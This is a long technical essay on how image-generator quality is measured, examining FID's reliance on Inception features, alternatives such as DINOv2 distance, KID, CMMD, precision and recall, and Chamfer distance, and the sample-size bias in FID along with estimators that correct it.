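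The projected GANs, which trained against an ImageNet network, may be part of the explanation. In the bedroom table they have two of the three lowest FIDs and the two lowest human error rates. Among the face models, Projected GAN likewise has a lower FID than StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 (3.46 against 5.30), and a lower human error rate (12% against 20%). FID arguably overrates these GANs rather than underrating diffusion models.

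Training against a ready-made classifier can't be the whole explanation, though. StyleGAN didn't do this, and it still beats iDDPM and DDPM on FID while doing worse in human evaluation. Neither did BigGAN or ADM. On ImageNet, BigGAN, an earlier GAN, has an FID of 7.94 against 11.84 for ADM without guidance, yet the human error rates were 16% for BigGAN and 27% for ADM. Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet, so the problem also affects subjects the network learned to classify.

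None of the 41 models generated images from free text. Extending the result to systems such as GLIDE or DALL-E 2 assumes that their flaws resemble those of the diffusion models in the study. This seems likely, but the study doesn't test it.

### FID within one training set-up

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider FID highly dependable for following a single training run, and they don't conclude that researchers should abandon it. A very high FID is a fairly reliable sign that training has failed, and when a team varies only the settings of one model, a lower FID usually means better images. Their evidence for FID's reliability in these cases is partly the experience of people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models, which is informal but hard to dismiss. FID becomes less reliable when two designs differ enough that one reproduces ImageNet-like details better for reasons unrelated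 to image quality.

This defence is sensible, and it explains how FID could be useful in everyday work but still mislead about the history of the field. An engineer comparing successive versions of a GAN holds most of the irrelevant differences fixed. The defence doesn't hold for the designs that must be compared to judge whether diffusion models were a leap forward.

FID and preference scores can disagree even within one model. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used text-to-image diffusion model, on captions from COCO. With either more denoising steps or stronger guidance, its images scored higher on ImageReward, a preference model, but FID got worse.

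To find out why, Lee and Kim split FID into a sum of contributions from separate directions in feature space, each a weighted combination of the 2,048 features. At 50 steps FID was 14.6, and a single direction accounted for 24% of it. To interpret that direction, they wrote pairs of opposite descriptions for 24 properties of photographs, used CLIP to find the COCO photographs that best fitted each description, and checked which differences in Inception features lined up with the direction. The best match was simplicity of composition. The generated images showed single, clean subjects more often than COCO's cluttered scenes do, and extra steps strengthened this tendency. This direction accounted for about two thirds of the rise in FID. Another direction, with 2.5% of the total, matched a group of ImageNet food classes that included Dungeness crab, mashed potato and burrito.

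FID was accurate here, because the images had become less like COCO, but most people wouldn't call a tidy composition a defect. Much of the change in zero-shot COCO FID from one model to the next may come from how crowded the pictures are.

### DINOv2 as a replacement

The Fréchet formula works with any network's features, so the obvious remedy is to replace Inception with another network. Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2, which learned from a large and varied collection of images without labels. In its training, one copy of the network learns to match the output of another copy that receives a different crop of the same picture. Fréchet distances computed from DINOv2 features are much larger than FIDs and not comparable with them. In Stein and colleagues' tests, held-out ImageNet photographs scored 21 and the best ImageNet generator scored 79.

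The evidence for DINOv2 is good. In heatmaps made by the method of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, DINOv2's sensitive regions covered the main objects and the structure of the whole image, whereas Inception's were concentrated on the object matching its top classification. In the bedroom table, DINOv2 distance ranks the models in the same order as human error rate, except that the transformer and the consistency model are swapped. Distances computed with a larger version of CLIP and a network called MAE also matched human judgments far better than Inception's did. Those from SwAV and the small version of CLIP matched less well. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had used that small version as their check, so the image sheets are stronger evidence than the 4.3% for their finding that portraits barely improved.

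Stein and colleagues used the same human data to help choose DINOv2 from nine networks and to show its success, so its lead over the runners-up may be partly luck. DINOv2 also makes mistakes. On faces, it gives nearly the same distance to StyleGAN2-ADA (515) and Efficient-VDVAE (514), a different kind of generator. Yet people were wrong 20% of the time with StyleGAN2-ADA and only 9% with Efficient-VDVAE, the lowest rate of all the face models. FID separates the two correctly, at 5.30 and 34.88.

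The DINOv2 distance also puts less weight on variety. When Stein and colleagues raised the guidance scale of the diffusion model DiT from 1.5 to 4, people found the images slightly more realistic, but each class had less variety. FID rose from 2.80 to 17.24, while the DINOv2 distance rose only from 79 to 99. Which response is better depends on how much the user values variety. Switching to DINOv2 doesn't remove the dependence on the reference set. When Lee and Kim repeated their analysis of COCO with DINOv2 features, simplicity of composition was again the largest direction, accounting for 14% of the distance. The DINOv2 distance also still relies on the assumption that features follow a bell curve, which is a reason some researchers prefer a measure called CMMD.

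### Can a model gain on DINOv2 unfairly?

Many recent generators use DINOv2 or its successor, DINOv3, in training. This recreates the situation of Projected FastGAN with a different network. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces LV-RAE, an autoencoder (a network that encodes images as numbers and decodes them again) whose encoding consists of DINOv3 features with fine detail added. A diffusion model trained to generate in this encoding has a slightly worse FID than one that uses a rival autoencoder, VA-VAE (2.42 against 2.23), but a clearly better DINOv2 distance (58.2 against 74.3). Its images may be better in ways that Inception misses, or they may only match DINO-like features more closely, and we can't tell which from these two metrics. Generating in a pretrained network's feature space doesn't guarantee a good DINOv2 distance,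 however. SVG also does this, and its distance was 130.4.

Some researchers already account for the overlap. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) describes a generator that works in a space built on DINOv2 features. The paper treats CMMD, computed there with another network's features, as the more independent measure for that generator.

The best test for an unfair gain is to train with one network's features and measure with another's. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) trained one-step generators with an added objective that aligned them with a chosen network. Alignment with ConvNeXt improved the ConvNeXt distance by 17% but made the CLIP distance 8% worse, as an unfair gain would. Alignment with DINOv2 improved the distances under CLIP and SigLIP by 18% to 20%, although neither of these networks, both trained on images and text, was used to train the generators.

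Other experiments support this. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) compares one-step generators trained to match the features of different networks. Of the generators trained with pretrained networks, the one that used Inception came last on nearly every measure under CLIP and DINOv2, so its FID did not carry over to those measures. The one that used DINOv3 came first on every CLIP measure. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned generators to make their images harder to tell from real ones in the feature space of a network trained without labels. For one model, FID fell from 9.38 to 2.62, and scores from preference models, which the training had not used, rose.

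Much of the gain from training with DINO features therefore seems to be real, and models can still improve on the DINOv2 distance. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance as the main metric for a new collection of 100 million training images. On ImageNet, images from every model tested, including those trained with DINOv2 features, were still further from the training photographs than held-out real photographs were.

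The risk grows when a team optimises the metric itself. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, fine-tuned generators directly on Fréchet distances. Training on Inception features lowered one model's FID to 0.81, but training on newer networks' features gave better-looking images with worse FIDs. They recommend averaging over six feature spaces. *AdvFD* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a learned noise pattern that lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 while visibly spoiling the images. That experiment used Inception, but DINOv2 also reduces an image to a fixed list of numbers, so it must have blind spots that a determined search could exploit.

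If a model from 2026 improves on the DINOv2 distance, the gain should be checked with a network that was not used in its training. Gains from 2021 and 2022 are easier to judge on this distance because DINOv2 came out in 2023, so no generator from those years can have trained on its features. Projected GANs, however, were already training against ImageNet classifiers in 2021.

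## What is lost when an image set becomes one number

FID also discards information after the network has processed the images, so better features would not remove all its weaknesses. A set of 50,000 images produces about 100 million feature values. The mean and covariance reduce these to about two million numbers, and the formula reduces the comparison with the reference set to one. FID compares only the mean and covariance, so two quite different sets of images can have an FID of zero. The score also combines realism and variety, so a change in FID doesn't show which of the two changed.

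### Different distributions with an FID of zero

Suppose a feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on real images, and a generator produces images where the feature is −1 half the time and +1 the other half. The generated values also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so FID is zero even though the feature varies continuously in the real images and takes only two values in the generated ones.

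Hao Chen, a statistician at the University of California, Davis, proves in *What FID Hides* that any distribution of features that varies at all has such a partner, a different distribution at distance zero. If the real features don't follow a bell curve, a bell curve with the same mean and covariance is one. If they do, two-valued features like those in the example work.

*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) shows how different two distributions with the same mean and covariance can be. It compares a reference distribution, a round bell curve in two dimensions with variance $\sigma^2$ along each axis, with a mixture of four smaller bell curves. These are centred at distance $\lambda$ to the left and right of the origin, and above and below it. Along either axis, two of the centres are $\lambda$ from the origin and the other two are at zero, which adds $\lambda^2/2$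 to the variance. Each smaller curve is therefore given a variance of $\sigma^2 - \lambda^2/2$, which keeps the total at $\sigma^2$. As $\lambda$ grew, the mixture split into four separate clusters, but the FID formula still gave zero.

The FID formula gives the smallest squared Fréchet distance that two distributions with given means and covariances can have. Sampling error aside, FID can therefore understate the distance between two sets of features but can't overstate it. It can still exaggerate progress, because a new generator may match the mean and covariance of the real images' features better than its predecessor did, while the differences that FID ignores stay the same or grow.

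How large such differences can be depends on the shape of real Inception features. These features have to separate 1,000 classes, so they probably form clusters rather than one smooth hump. Jayasumana and colleagues ran three standard tests for a bell-curve shape on the features of 30,000 COCO photographs, and all three rejected it with near certainty. According to the *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID*, one test statistic lay 19,023 standard deviations from its expected value. CLIP features failed the tests too. With 30,000 images, even a modest departure from a bell curve would fail these tests, and comparing means and covariances is meaningful for features of any shape. But the results confirm that a generator could match both and still get a lot wrong.

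### Noise that scores better than photographs

Chen built an extreme case from 512 images of random noise, each 64×64 pixels, by adjusting the pixels step by step until the mean and covariance of the images' Inception features came close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The adjusted images still look like noise to a person, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 held-out photographs scored 58.6. When Chen repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and the photographs scored 76.0.

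This comparison favours the noise in two ways. The photographs' score of 58.6 is almost entirely sampling error, because 512 images are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. Chen also scored the noise images against the same photographs they had been adapted to. The experiment still shows that a low FID doesn't guarantee recognisable pictures, but the size of the gap means little.

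In a fairer test, Chen used features without images, sampling them from a two-humped distribution with the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features. With 2,000 samples in each set, these features had an FID of 24.5, compared with 24.3 for a second set of real images. With 25,000, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99, so the larger samples did not make the two distributions easier to distinguish by FID.

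Chen also altered real features in eight ways and checked how often FID scored a severe change as worse than a mild one. It did so in at least 98% of pairs when the change shifted the mean, made features vary together in a linear way or moved some images far from all real ones. When the change altered the shape of the feature distribution but left the mean and covariance intact, the rate was 45% to 55%, about what chance would produce. When the change reduced variety, the rate was only 27%. However, those sets contained just 200 images each. With 5,000 portraits from StyleGAN2-ADA, FID rose every time Chen reduced their variety.

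None of this shows that FID has been misleading about a real model, because ordinary generators aren't trained to match the mean and covariance of Inception features. Google's text-to-image model Muse does provide such evidence.

### The Muse experiment

Muse builds an image over several rounds of refinement. Jayasumana and colleagues compared the full version, which uses 24 rounds to make the basic image and 8 to enlarge it, to a version they stopped after 20 and 3 rounds. Both versions used the same random seeds, so the images in each pair had similar content and differed mainly in quality. Three raters judged each pair for 1,633 prompts. The full version won 92.5% of the comparisons and the shortened one 6.9%, with no winner in the rest.

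The shortened model had a better (lower) FID than the full model, at 18.42 against 21.40. Every other shortened version that Jayasumana and colleagues tried also scored better than the full model. When they replaced about a fifth of the tokens in Muse's finished images with random ones, the pictures became visibly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02.

The raters saw images made from different prompts than the COCO captions used for the FID scores, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a lopsided vote. The main experiment concerns only one model, so it's harder to know how common such reversals are. But Lee and Kim found that extra denoising steps worsened the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5 while raising its preference score, which suggests that Muse is not an isolated case.

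The experiment alone doesn't tell us whether the features or the summary caused the error. Two alternatives to FID help to separate them.

### What KID and CMMD repair

Both measures use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a kernel, a function $k$ that gives the similarity of two images' features, and it compares average similarities within and between the sets:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

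Here $x$ and $x'$ are two real images, and $y$ and $y'$ are two generated ones. If the sets have the same distribution, a real image resembles a generated one as much as it resembles another real one, and the result is zero.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) keeps the Inception features and uses the kernel $(x \cdot y/2048 + 1)^3$. The cube expands into products of up to three features, so KID compares means, covariances and third-order patterns such as lopsidedness. Unlike FID, it has no bias from sample size. But KID is zero for any two distributions that agree up to third order, and Chen's noise images got a slightly better KID than the photographs.

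Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which changes both the features and the kernel. It takes its features from a large version of CLIP and uses the kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ with $\sigma = 10$. They multiply the resulting distance by 1,000 to make it readable. This kernel is equivalent to an infinite sum of polynomials, so in principle CMMD can detect any difference between two distributions.

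| Measure | Features | What it compares | Full Muse | Shortened Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Inception | Mean and covariance | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | Inception | Patterns up to third order | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | CLIP | Any difference, in principle | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Lower is better for all three, so only CMMD agrees with the raters. KID doesn't assume that the features follow a bell curve, yet it gives the same wrong result as FID, which suggests that the error comes mostly from the Inception features.

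CMMD's settings support this reading. The CLIP features have length one, so the squared distance between two images is at most 4. With $\sigma = 10$, the kernel therefore stays between 0.98 and 1, where an exponential is almost a straight line. If we replace it with that line, $1 - \|x-y\|^2/200$, the MMD formula becomes $\|m_x - m_y\|^2/100$, which depends only on the two means. The terms this line leaves out can add at most about 0.1 to the final score. Most of the difference between 0.721 and 0.951 must therefore come from the average CLIP features of the two image sets. Jayasumana and colleagues found that the choice of $\sigma$ hardly affected CMMD's trends, as one would expect if the score depends almost entirely on the means.

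In theory, CMMD avoids FID's assumption that image features follow a bell curve, but in practice it probably works well because it uses CLIP features. Two image sets with the same average CLIP features would get a very low CMMD even if they differed greatly in other ways. CMMD is therefore a useful check on FID, but it does little to solve the matched-moment problem and still produces only a single number.

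### Too little variety or too much

Suppose again that a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the real images. A generator with the right mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an FID of 0.25, and so does one with a standard deviation of 1.5. The first makes images that are too alike, and the second makes many that are unlike anything real. FID can't distinguish them because it squares the difference between the real and generated standard deviations, so a spread that is too small counts the same as one that is too large by the same amount.

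Precision and recall separate the two faults. Precision is the share of generated images that fall near real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall near generated ones. The usual definition of "near" comes from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), which places a ball around each real image in feature space, with a radius equal to the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the real images. A generated image counts as near the real ones if it lies in at least one of these balls. Recall uses balls built the same way around the generated images.

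As a small example, suppose each image has one feature and $k = 1$. Three real photographs of dogs have the values 1, 2 and 4, and two of cats have 10 and 11.

| Real image | Distance to nearest other real image | Its ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 to 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 to 11 |
| 11 | 1 | 10 to 12 |

A generator produces images at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 7. The first four fall inside the balls around the real dogs. The image at 7 falls in the gap between dogs and cats, so precision is 4/5, or 0.8. For recall, the balls are drawn around the generated images instead. The first four each have a neighbour at distance 1, so their balls together run from 0.5 to 5.5. The stray image is 2.5 away from its nearest neighbour, so its ball runs from 4.5 to 9.5. These balls contain all three real dogs and neither real cat, so recall is 3/5, or 0.6. Both scores correctly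 reflect that the generator makes decent dogs, no cats and one stray image.

### BigGAN-deep against ADM-G

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) used precision and recall to compare the diffusion model ADM with BigGAN-deep, then the leading GAN on ImageNet. The table gives their results at 256×256 pixels, with ADM-G standing for ADM with guidance. It also includes VQ-VAE-2, a 2019 model that, like DALL-E, generates an image as a sequence of tokens.

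| Model | Kind | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE-2 | Token by token | 31.11 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| iDDPM | Diffusion | 12.26 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| ADM | Diffusion | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| ADM-G, scale 1 | Diffusion | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| ADM-G, scale 10 | Diffusion | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

From BigGAN-deep to the better setting of ADM-G, FID fell by about 0.6 halvings. Precision dropped slightly, from 0.87 to 0.82, while recall almost doubled. Recall also rose at 128×128 pixels, from 0.35 to 0.59, and at 512×512 pixels, from 0.29 to 0.42, while precision again fell a little. A large break therefore appears in the recall of the leading model but not in precision.

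Dhariwal and Nichol judged the images from their diffusion model and a GAN to be of similar quality, but found that the diffusion model covered cases the GAN missed, such as close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos and a tench (a fish that anglers like to pose with) without a person holding it.

But earlier models had already reached high recall. VQ-VAE-2 had reached 0.57 two years earlier, though most of its images fell outside the real photographs' balls. In February 2021, before ADM, *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* reported a small diffusion model with better recall than BigGAN-deep at 64×64 pixels (0.72 against 0.59) but a worse FID (6.92 against 4.06). ADM-G was new in combining recall above 0.5 with precision above 0.8, an advance that neither measure shows when plotted alone over all kinds of model.

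The pattern also depends on what the images show. On LSUN's bedrooms, horses and cats, where Dhariwal and Nichol used no guidance, ADM beat StyleGAN or StyleGAN2 by 0.05 to 0.08 in precision and 0.03 to 0.09 in recall. Diffusion's advantage on these sets was smaller and more evenly split between the two measures.

### How guidance moves both scores

The two ADM-G rows in the table come from the same trained networks. Dhariwal and Nichol used an earlier form of guidance that relies on a separate classifier. At each denoising step, the classifier estimates how likely the noisy image is to belong to the desired class, and the sampler shifts the image to raise this probability. The scale sets the size of the shift. Increasing it from 1 to 10 raised precision from 0.82 to 0.88 and lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.32, bringing both close to BigGAN-deep's values.

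Chen found larger changes in precision and recall with classifier-free guidance on six ImageNet classes. Without guidance, the diffusion model DiT had a recall of 0.75 and a precision between 0.40 and 0.65, depending on the class. At a guidance scale of 8, precision reached as much as 0.89 while recall fell as low as 0.025. FID was lowest at a scale of 2 and rose on either side, so a varied set with many failures can have the same FID as a polished set with hardly any variety.

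GANs have a control called truncation, which restricts the random inputs to values near the centre of their range. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) describes its effects as similar to those of guidance. In Chen's test on StyleGAN2-ADA, strong truncation raised precision from 0.82 to 0.96 and lowered recall from 0.75 to 0.22, measured against the GAN's own untruncated portraits. But heavy truncation can't explain BigGAN-deep's recall of 0.28, because Dhariwal and Nichol ran that model with the least truncation they tested.

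The fairest comparison is between curves, since each model can produce a range of results. Dhariwal and Nichol plotted these curves for ImageNet at 128×128 pixels. Guided diffusion had the better combination of precision and recall up to a certain precision, but couldn't reach the highest precision that BigGAN-deep reached with truncation. A claim that diffusion "beat" GANs in 2021 therefore assumes that variety matters. Based on these curves, someone who needed a few clean pictures and didn't mind if they looked alike had little reason to switch to diffusion.

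ADM-G's FID could overstate the quality of its images because the classifier that steers it was trained on the ImageNet classes. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* notes that such steering resembles an adversarial attack on a classifier. The paper's own method uses no classifier and still produces images of very high fidelity, so the gains from guidance can't all come from fooling a classifier.

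### The features behind precision

The finding that precision did not change is less certain than it seems, because precision and recall are usually computed from Inception features and can inherit their bias. BigGAN-deep has much higher precision than ADM without guidance (0.87 against 0.69), but participants in Stein and colleagues' study mistook unguided ADM's images for real ones more often than BigGAN's. If human judgment is the standard for realism, the precision scores put these models in the wrong order.

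*The Fault in Our Metrics*, by Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, found that DiT beat BigGAN on both precision and recall when measured with DINOv2 features. On 100,000 generated ImageNet pictures per model, BigGAN had a precision of 0.12 and a recall of 0.06, while DiT had 0.26 and 0.35. DiT is a later and stronger model than ADM-G, so this isn't a repeat of the 2021 comparison, but it makes it doubtful that diffusion's lead over GANs lay in variety alone.

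The values also depend heavily on $k$, because a larger $k$ means larger balls. For one recent generator, Vashist and colleagues measured a precision of 0.52 with $k = 1$, 0.78 with $k = 3$ and 0.95 with $k = 10$ on the same images. The choice of $k$ probably explains a discrepancy between the two OpenAI papers of 2021. Both report an FID of 4.06 for BigGAN-deep at 64×64 pixels, but its precision is 0.86 in the earlier paper, which used $k = 5$, and 0.79 in the later one. This gap of 0.07 is larger than the difference in precision between BigGAN-deep and ADM-G at 256×256 pixels, so it is risky to build a trend from precision scores in different papers without checking how each team computed them.

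### When the balls are too large

In the example with dogs and cats, suppose the stray image moves from 7 to 8. It still resembles nothing real, and precision stays at 0.8. But its nearest neighbour is now 3.5 away, so its ball grows to span 4.5 to 11.5, which includes both cats. Recall rises from 0.6 to 1, although the generator still can't produce a cat.

Two related scores, density and coverage, avoid this by using only the balls around real images. Coverage is the share of those balls that contain at least one generated image. In the example it is 0.6 whether the stray image is at 7 or at 8. Density is the average number of real balls that each generated image falls into, divided by $k$. Here the generated images fall into 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 balls, which gives 1.2, so density can exceed one. *CADMA* (2026) notes another advantage, that the real balls need computing only once and can be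 reused for every generator.

Balls around real images can still cover too much. Vashist and colleagues show this with five real points at the corners of a regular pentagon. The generated set consists of a slightly larger pentagon, rotated so that its corners lie between the real ones, and a point at the centre. Although no generated point coincides with a real one, with $k = 1$ precision, recall and coverage are all 1 and density is 2.5. The means and covariances also match, so the Fréchet distance is zero. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes a more extreme case, in which a generator merely copies the two training images that are furthest apart. The ball around each copy reaches as far as the other copy and contains the entire training set. The two copies therefore get perfect precision and, very probably, perfect recall.

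These constructions use very few points, and with thousands of images the balls are smaller relative to the whole set. To test whether the problem persists with real images, Vashist and colleagues took 5,000 pictures from the internet, encoded them with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, added noise to the encoding and decoded them again. Precision and recall under DINOv2 stayed at 1.00 across six increasing levels of visible damage, and coverage fell to 0.99. On ImageNet pictures with Inception features, precision fell only to 0.96.

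The test makes damage hard for precision to detect, because every damaged picture has its own original in the reference set. The picture stays inside the ball around that original unless the damage moves it further than the distance from the original to its third-nearest other photograph. A generator's images have no such originals, so precision may respond better to flaws in practice. The test still shows that the balls are wide enough to hold plainly damaged pictures.

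Vashist and colleagues also fault recall for staying near 0.5 when they scored 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 real photographs as if a generator had made them. This objection is weaker. A source of real photographs is equally good at all three sample sizes, so a constant score is arguably correct.

Recall works reasonably well when whole categories go missing. In another of their tests, it fell from 0.71 to 0.36 as the number of classes in the set dropped from 1,000 to 100. But recall measures only whether something is present, not how often it appears, so FID is the better measure of proportions. When 100 classes grew from 10% to 90% of the images, recall rose from 0.71 to 0.74, while FID went from 0.76 to 26.64.

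*CADMA* tries to make recall reflect proportions by pairing images, so that each generated image can account for only one real image. One test gradually moved samples from six of seven clusters into the remaining one, so that a correct score would fall from 1 to 1/7. Averaged over this and three similar tests, ordinary recall was off by 0.21 and the pairing method by 0.03. Another alternative, β-recall, replaces the many small balls used in ordinary recall with a single large one that holds a chosen share of the images, as *Position* (2025) explains. It did worse than ordinary recall in *CADMA*'s tests, with an average error of 0.36.

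### Measuring the distance itself

Vashist and colleagues propose dropping the balls altogether. Their Chamfer distance, which they adapted from the comparison of 3D shapes, records how far away the nearest image is instead of whether it falls inside a limit. With generated images $y_1,\dots,y_M$ and real images $x_1,\dots,x_N$,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \min_i \|y_j - x_i\|, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j \|x_i - y_j\|.$$

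Lower is better for both fidelity and coverage. In the example, moving the stray image from 7 to 8 brings it closer to the cats, so fidelity improves from 1.0 to 0.8 and coverage from 1.7 to 1.3, though neither becomes perfect. In the test with damaged internet pictures, Chamfer fidelity got worse at every level, by 11% in total.

The table gives some of their ImageNet results. Every metric except FID uses DINOv2 features. StyleGAN-XL is a 2022 GAN trained with the Projected GAN method, and IMM is a fast model related to diffusion models.

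| Model | FID | Precision | Recall | Chamfer fidelity | Chamfer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 6.67 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 81.8 | 70.7 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
| DiT | 1.92 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| IMM, one step | 8.11 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 80.5 | 60.0 |

StyleGAN-XL and DiT have nearly the same FID, but DiT does much better on both Chamfer distances, and its lead in fidelity (18.2) is about twice its lead in coverage (8.7). This is almost the reverse of the 2021 figures, in which diffusion had higher recall and slightly lower precision. The two comparisons use different models as well as different measures, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat "more variety, same realism" as an established account of what diffusion models added.

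IMM's recall looks like the cat problem on a large scale. Its one-step images are far from any real photograph, so their balls are probably wide. IMM gets a higher recall than DiT even though its Chamfer coverage is much worse.

Chamfer distance also has limits. It can only be as good as the features it uses, and a generator trained with DINOv2 features may have an advantage when it is measured with the same network. With Inception features, one recent generator scored 10.50 on fidelity, slightly better than the 10.59 that real photographs scored against other real photographs. Fidelity scores depend on how close each generated image is to a real one, so typical pictures do well, and exact copies of the reference images would score a perfect zero.

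Chamfer distance is also a poor measure of wrong proportions, since one nearby image is enough to cover a real one. When the 100 favoured classes made up half of the set instead of a tenth, Chamfer coverage worsened by under 2%, while FID rose tenfold. The evidence for Chamfer distance comes from controlled damage and from looking at samples, and doesn't include a test against human ratings like the one Stein and colleagues ran for DINOv2. Coverage also improves when a team generates more images with the same generator, so two Chamfer scores are comparable only if both teams generated the same number of images.

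## Sample size, resizing and compression

FID falls when a team samples more images from the same generator. It also depends on the software used to shrink the images and the file format used to store them. If any of these differ between two papers, part of the difference between their scores has nothing to do with the models.

### Why FID from a finite sample is too high

A perfect generator, whose images have exactly the same feature distribution as real images, has a true FID of zero. Any sample of its images will still have a slightly different mean and covariance by chance, and because FID can't go below zero, these differences always raise the score. Using more images makes the differences smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

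Most of the excess in FID from a limited sample comes from errors in the estimated covariance. Suppose the 2,048 features are independent standard normal variables, and that we know the mean and covariance of the real images exactly. With $N$ generated images, the squared error in each feature's mean is $1/N$ on average, so the means add $2{,}048/N$ to FID. The covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and the error in each adds about $1/(2N)$. With 50,000 images, the means add 0.04 and the covariance adds 21. Real Inception features are far from independent, and their excess is much smaller.

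Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, give a more general argument. FID is a smooth function $G$ of averages over the generated images. If the true average is $I$ and the sample average is $I + \xi$, then

$$G(I+\xi) \approx G(I) + \xi\,G'(I) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^2\,G''(I).$$

The middle term averages to zero because $\xi$ is too high as often as it is too low. The last term remains because $\xi^2$ is never negative, and its average shrinks as $1/N$. FID computed from $N$ images is therefore about the true FID plus $K/N$. The constant $K$ differs between generators because it depends on how much their features vary.

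As a result, sample size can change a ranking. In the example with independent features, suppose a second generator produces images that are slightly too alike, with a standard deviation of 0.95 for every feature. Its true FID is $2{,}048 \times 0.05^2 = 5.1$, but its excess is about 5% smaller than the perfect generator's. With 50,000 images, the perfect generator scores about 21 and the second about 25. With 5,000 images, the perfect generator scores about 210 and the second about 205, so the worse generator gets the lower (better) score.

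Chong and Forsyth found a reversal like this in practice. They trained two copies of DCGAN, an early GAN, and which copy had the lower FID depended on the number of images. They also plotted FID against $1/N$ for five GANs. The points lay close to straight lines, as the argument implies, and the slopes differed a lot. But the five GANs were trained on different photographs, so the plots don't show how much $K$ varies between models trained for the same task.

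### Real photographs scored as a generator's output

*The Fault in Our Metrics* contains a good, though unintended, test of the $1/N$ rule. It reports the FID of random subsets of the ImageNet training photographs against all 1.2 million. The scores were 4.13 for 10,000 photographs, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000.

If FID equals $a + c/N$, the first and last scores are enough to find both constants:

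$$c = \frac{4.13 - 0.85}{1/10{,}000 - 1/50{,}000} = 41{,}000, \qquad a = 4.13 - \frac{41{,}000}{10{,}000} = 0.03.$$

The formula then predicts $0.03 + 41{,}000/30{,}000 = 1.40$ for 30,000 photographs, close to the measured 1.37. Its estimate for an unlimited sample is 0.03, close to the correct answer of zero, so nearly all of each score is sampling error.

Going from 10,000 images to 50,000 lowers FID by 3.3 points when nothing else changes, which is more than the 2.4-point step from BigGAN-deep to ADM-G on ImageNet. The paper draws a different lesson, also correct but less useful for reading a historical series, that a low FID doesn't prove a model has learned the full variety of the data, since under 1% of the training set is enough to get one.

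The effect is even larger with small samples, which are common in medicine. In *M3-Score*, the average FID of one radiology image generator fell from 169.5 to 67.3 as the sample size grew twentyfold.

### Estimating the score for an unlimited sample

Chong and Forsyth turned the straight-line pattern into a correction, which they call FID∞:

1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their features.
2. Compute FID on 15 random subsets, ranging from 5,000 images to all 50,000.
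3. Fit a straight line to these scores as a function of $1/N$.
4. Read off the line's value at $1/N = 0$, which corresponds to infinitely many images.

The researchers couldn't check their estimate of FID for infinitely many images, so they tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID of 100,000. The predictions were accurate.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) propose two better estimators in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*. They first prove that, for normally distributed features, ordinary FID's overestimate can grow with the square of the number of features, while its random error grows much more slowly. The error in ordinary FID is therefore mostly a consistent overestimate, which a correction can remove.

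The first estimator, VALE, refines the extrapolation. It can fit a curve with a $1/N^2$ term as well as a $1/N$ term, and it gives more weight to larger subsets because their scores are less noisy. The second, RTD, uses about 60% of the images to estimate the covariance roughly and the rest to calculate the remaining error one term at a time. Each term is a product of several estimates, and RTD takes each estimate from a separate batch of images so that no error is multiplied by itself. In ordinary FID, multiplying an error by itself produces the $\xi^2$ term.

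The test covered seven ImageNet generators, including GANs, diffusion models and models that build an image one scale at a time. The table gives the average error in FID.

| Estimator | 10,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FID | 3.59 | 0.63 |
| FID∞ | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| VALE (with the $1/N^2$ term) | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| RTD | 101.59 | 0.08 |

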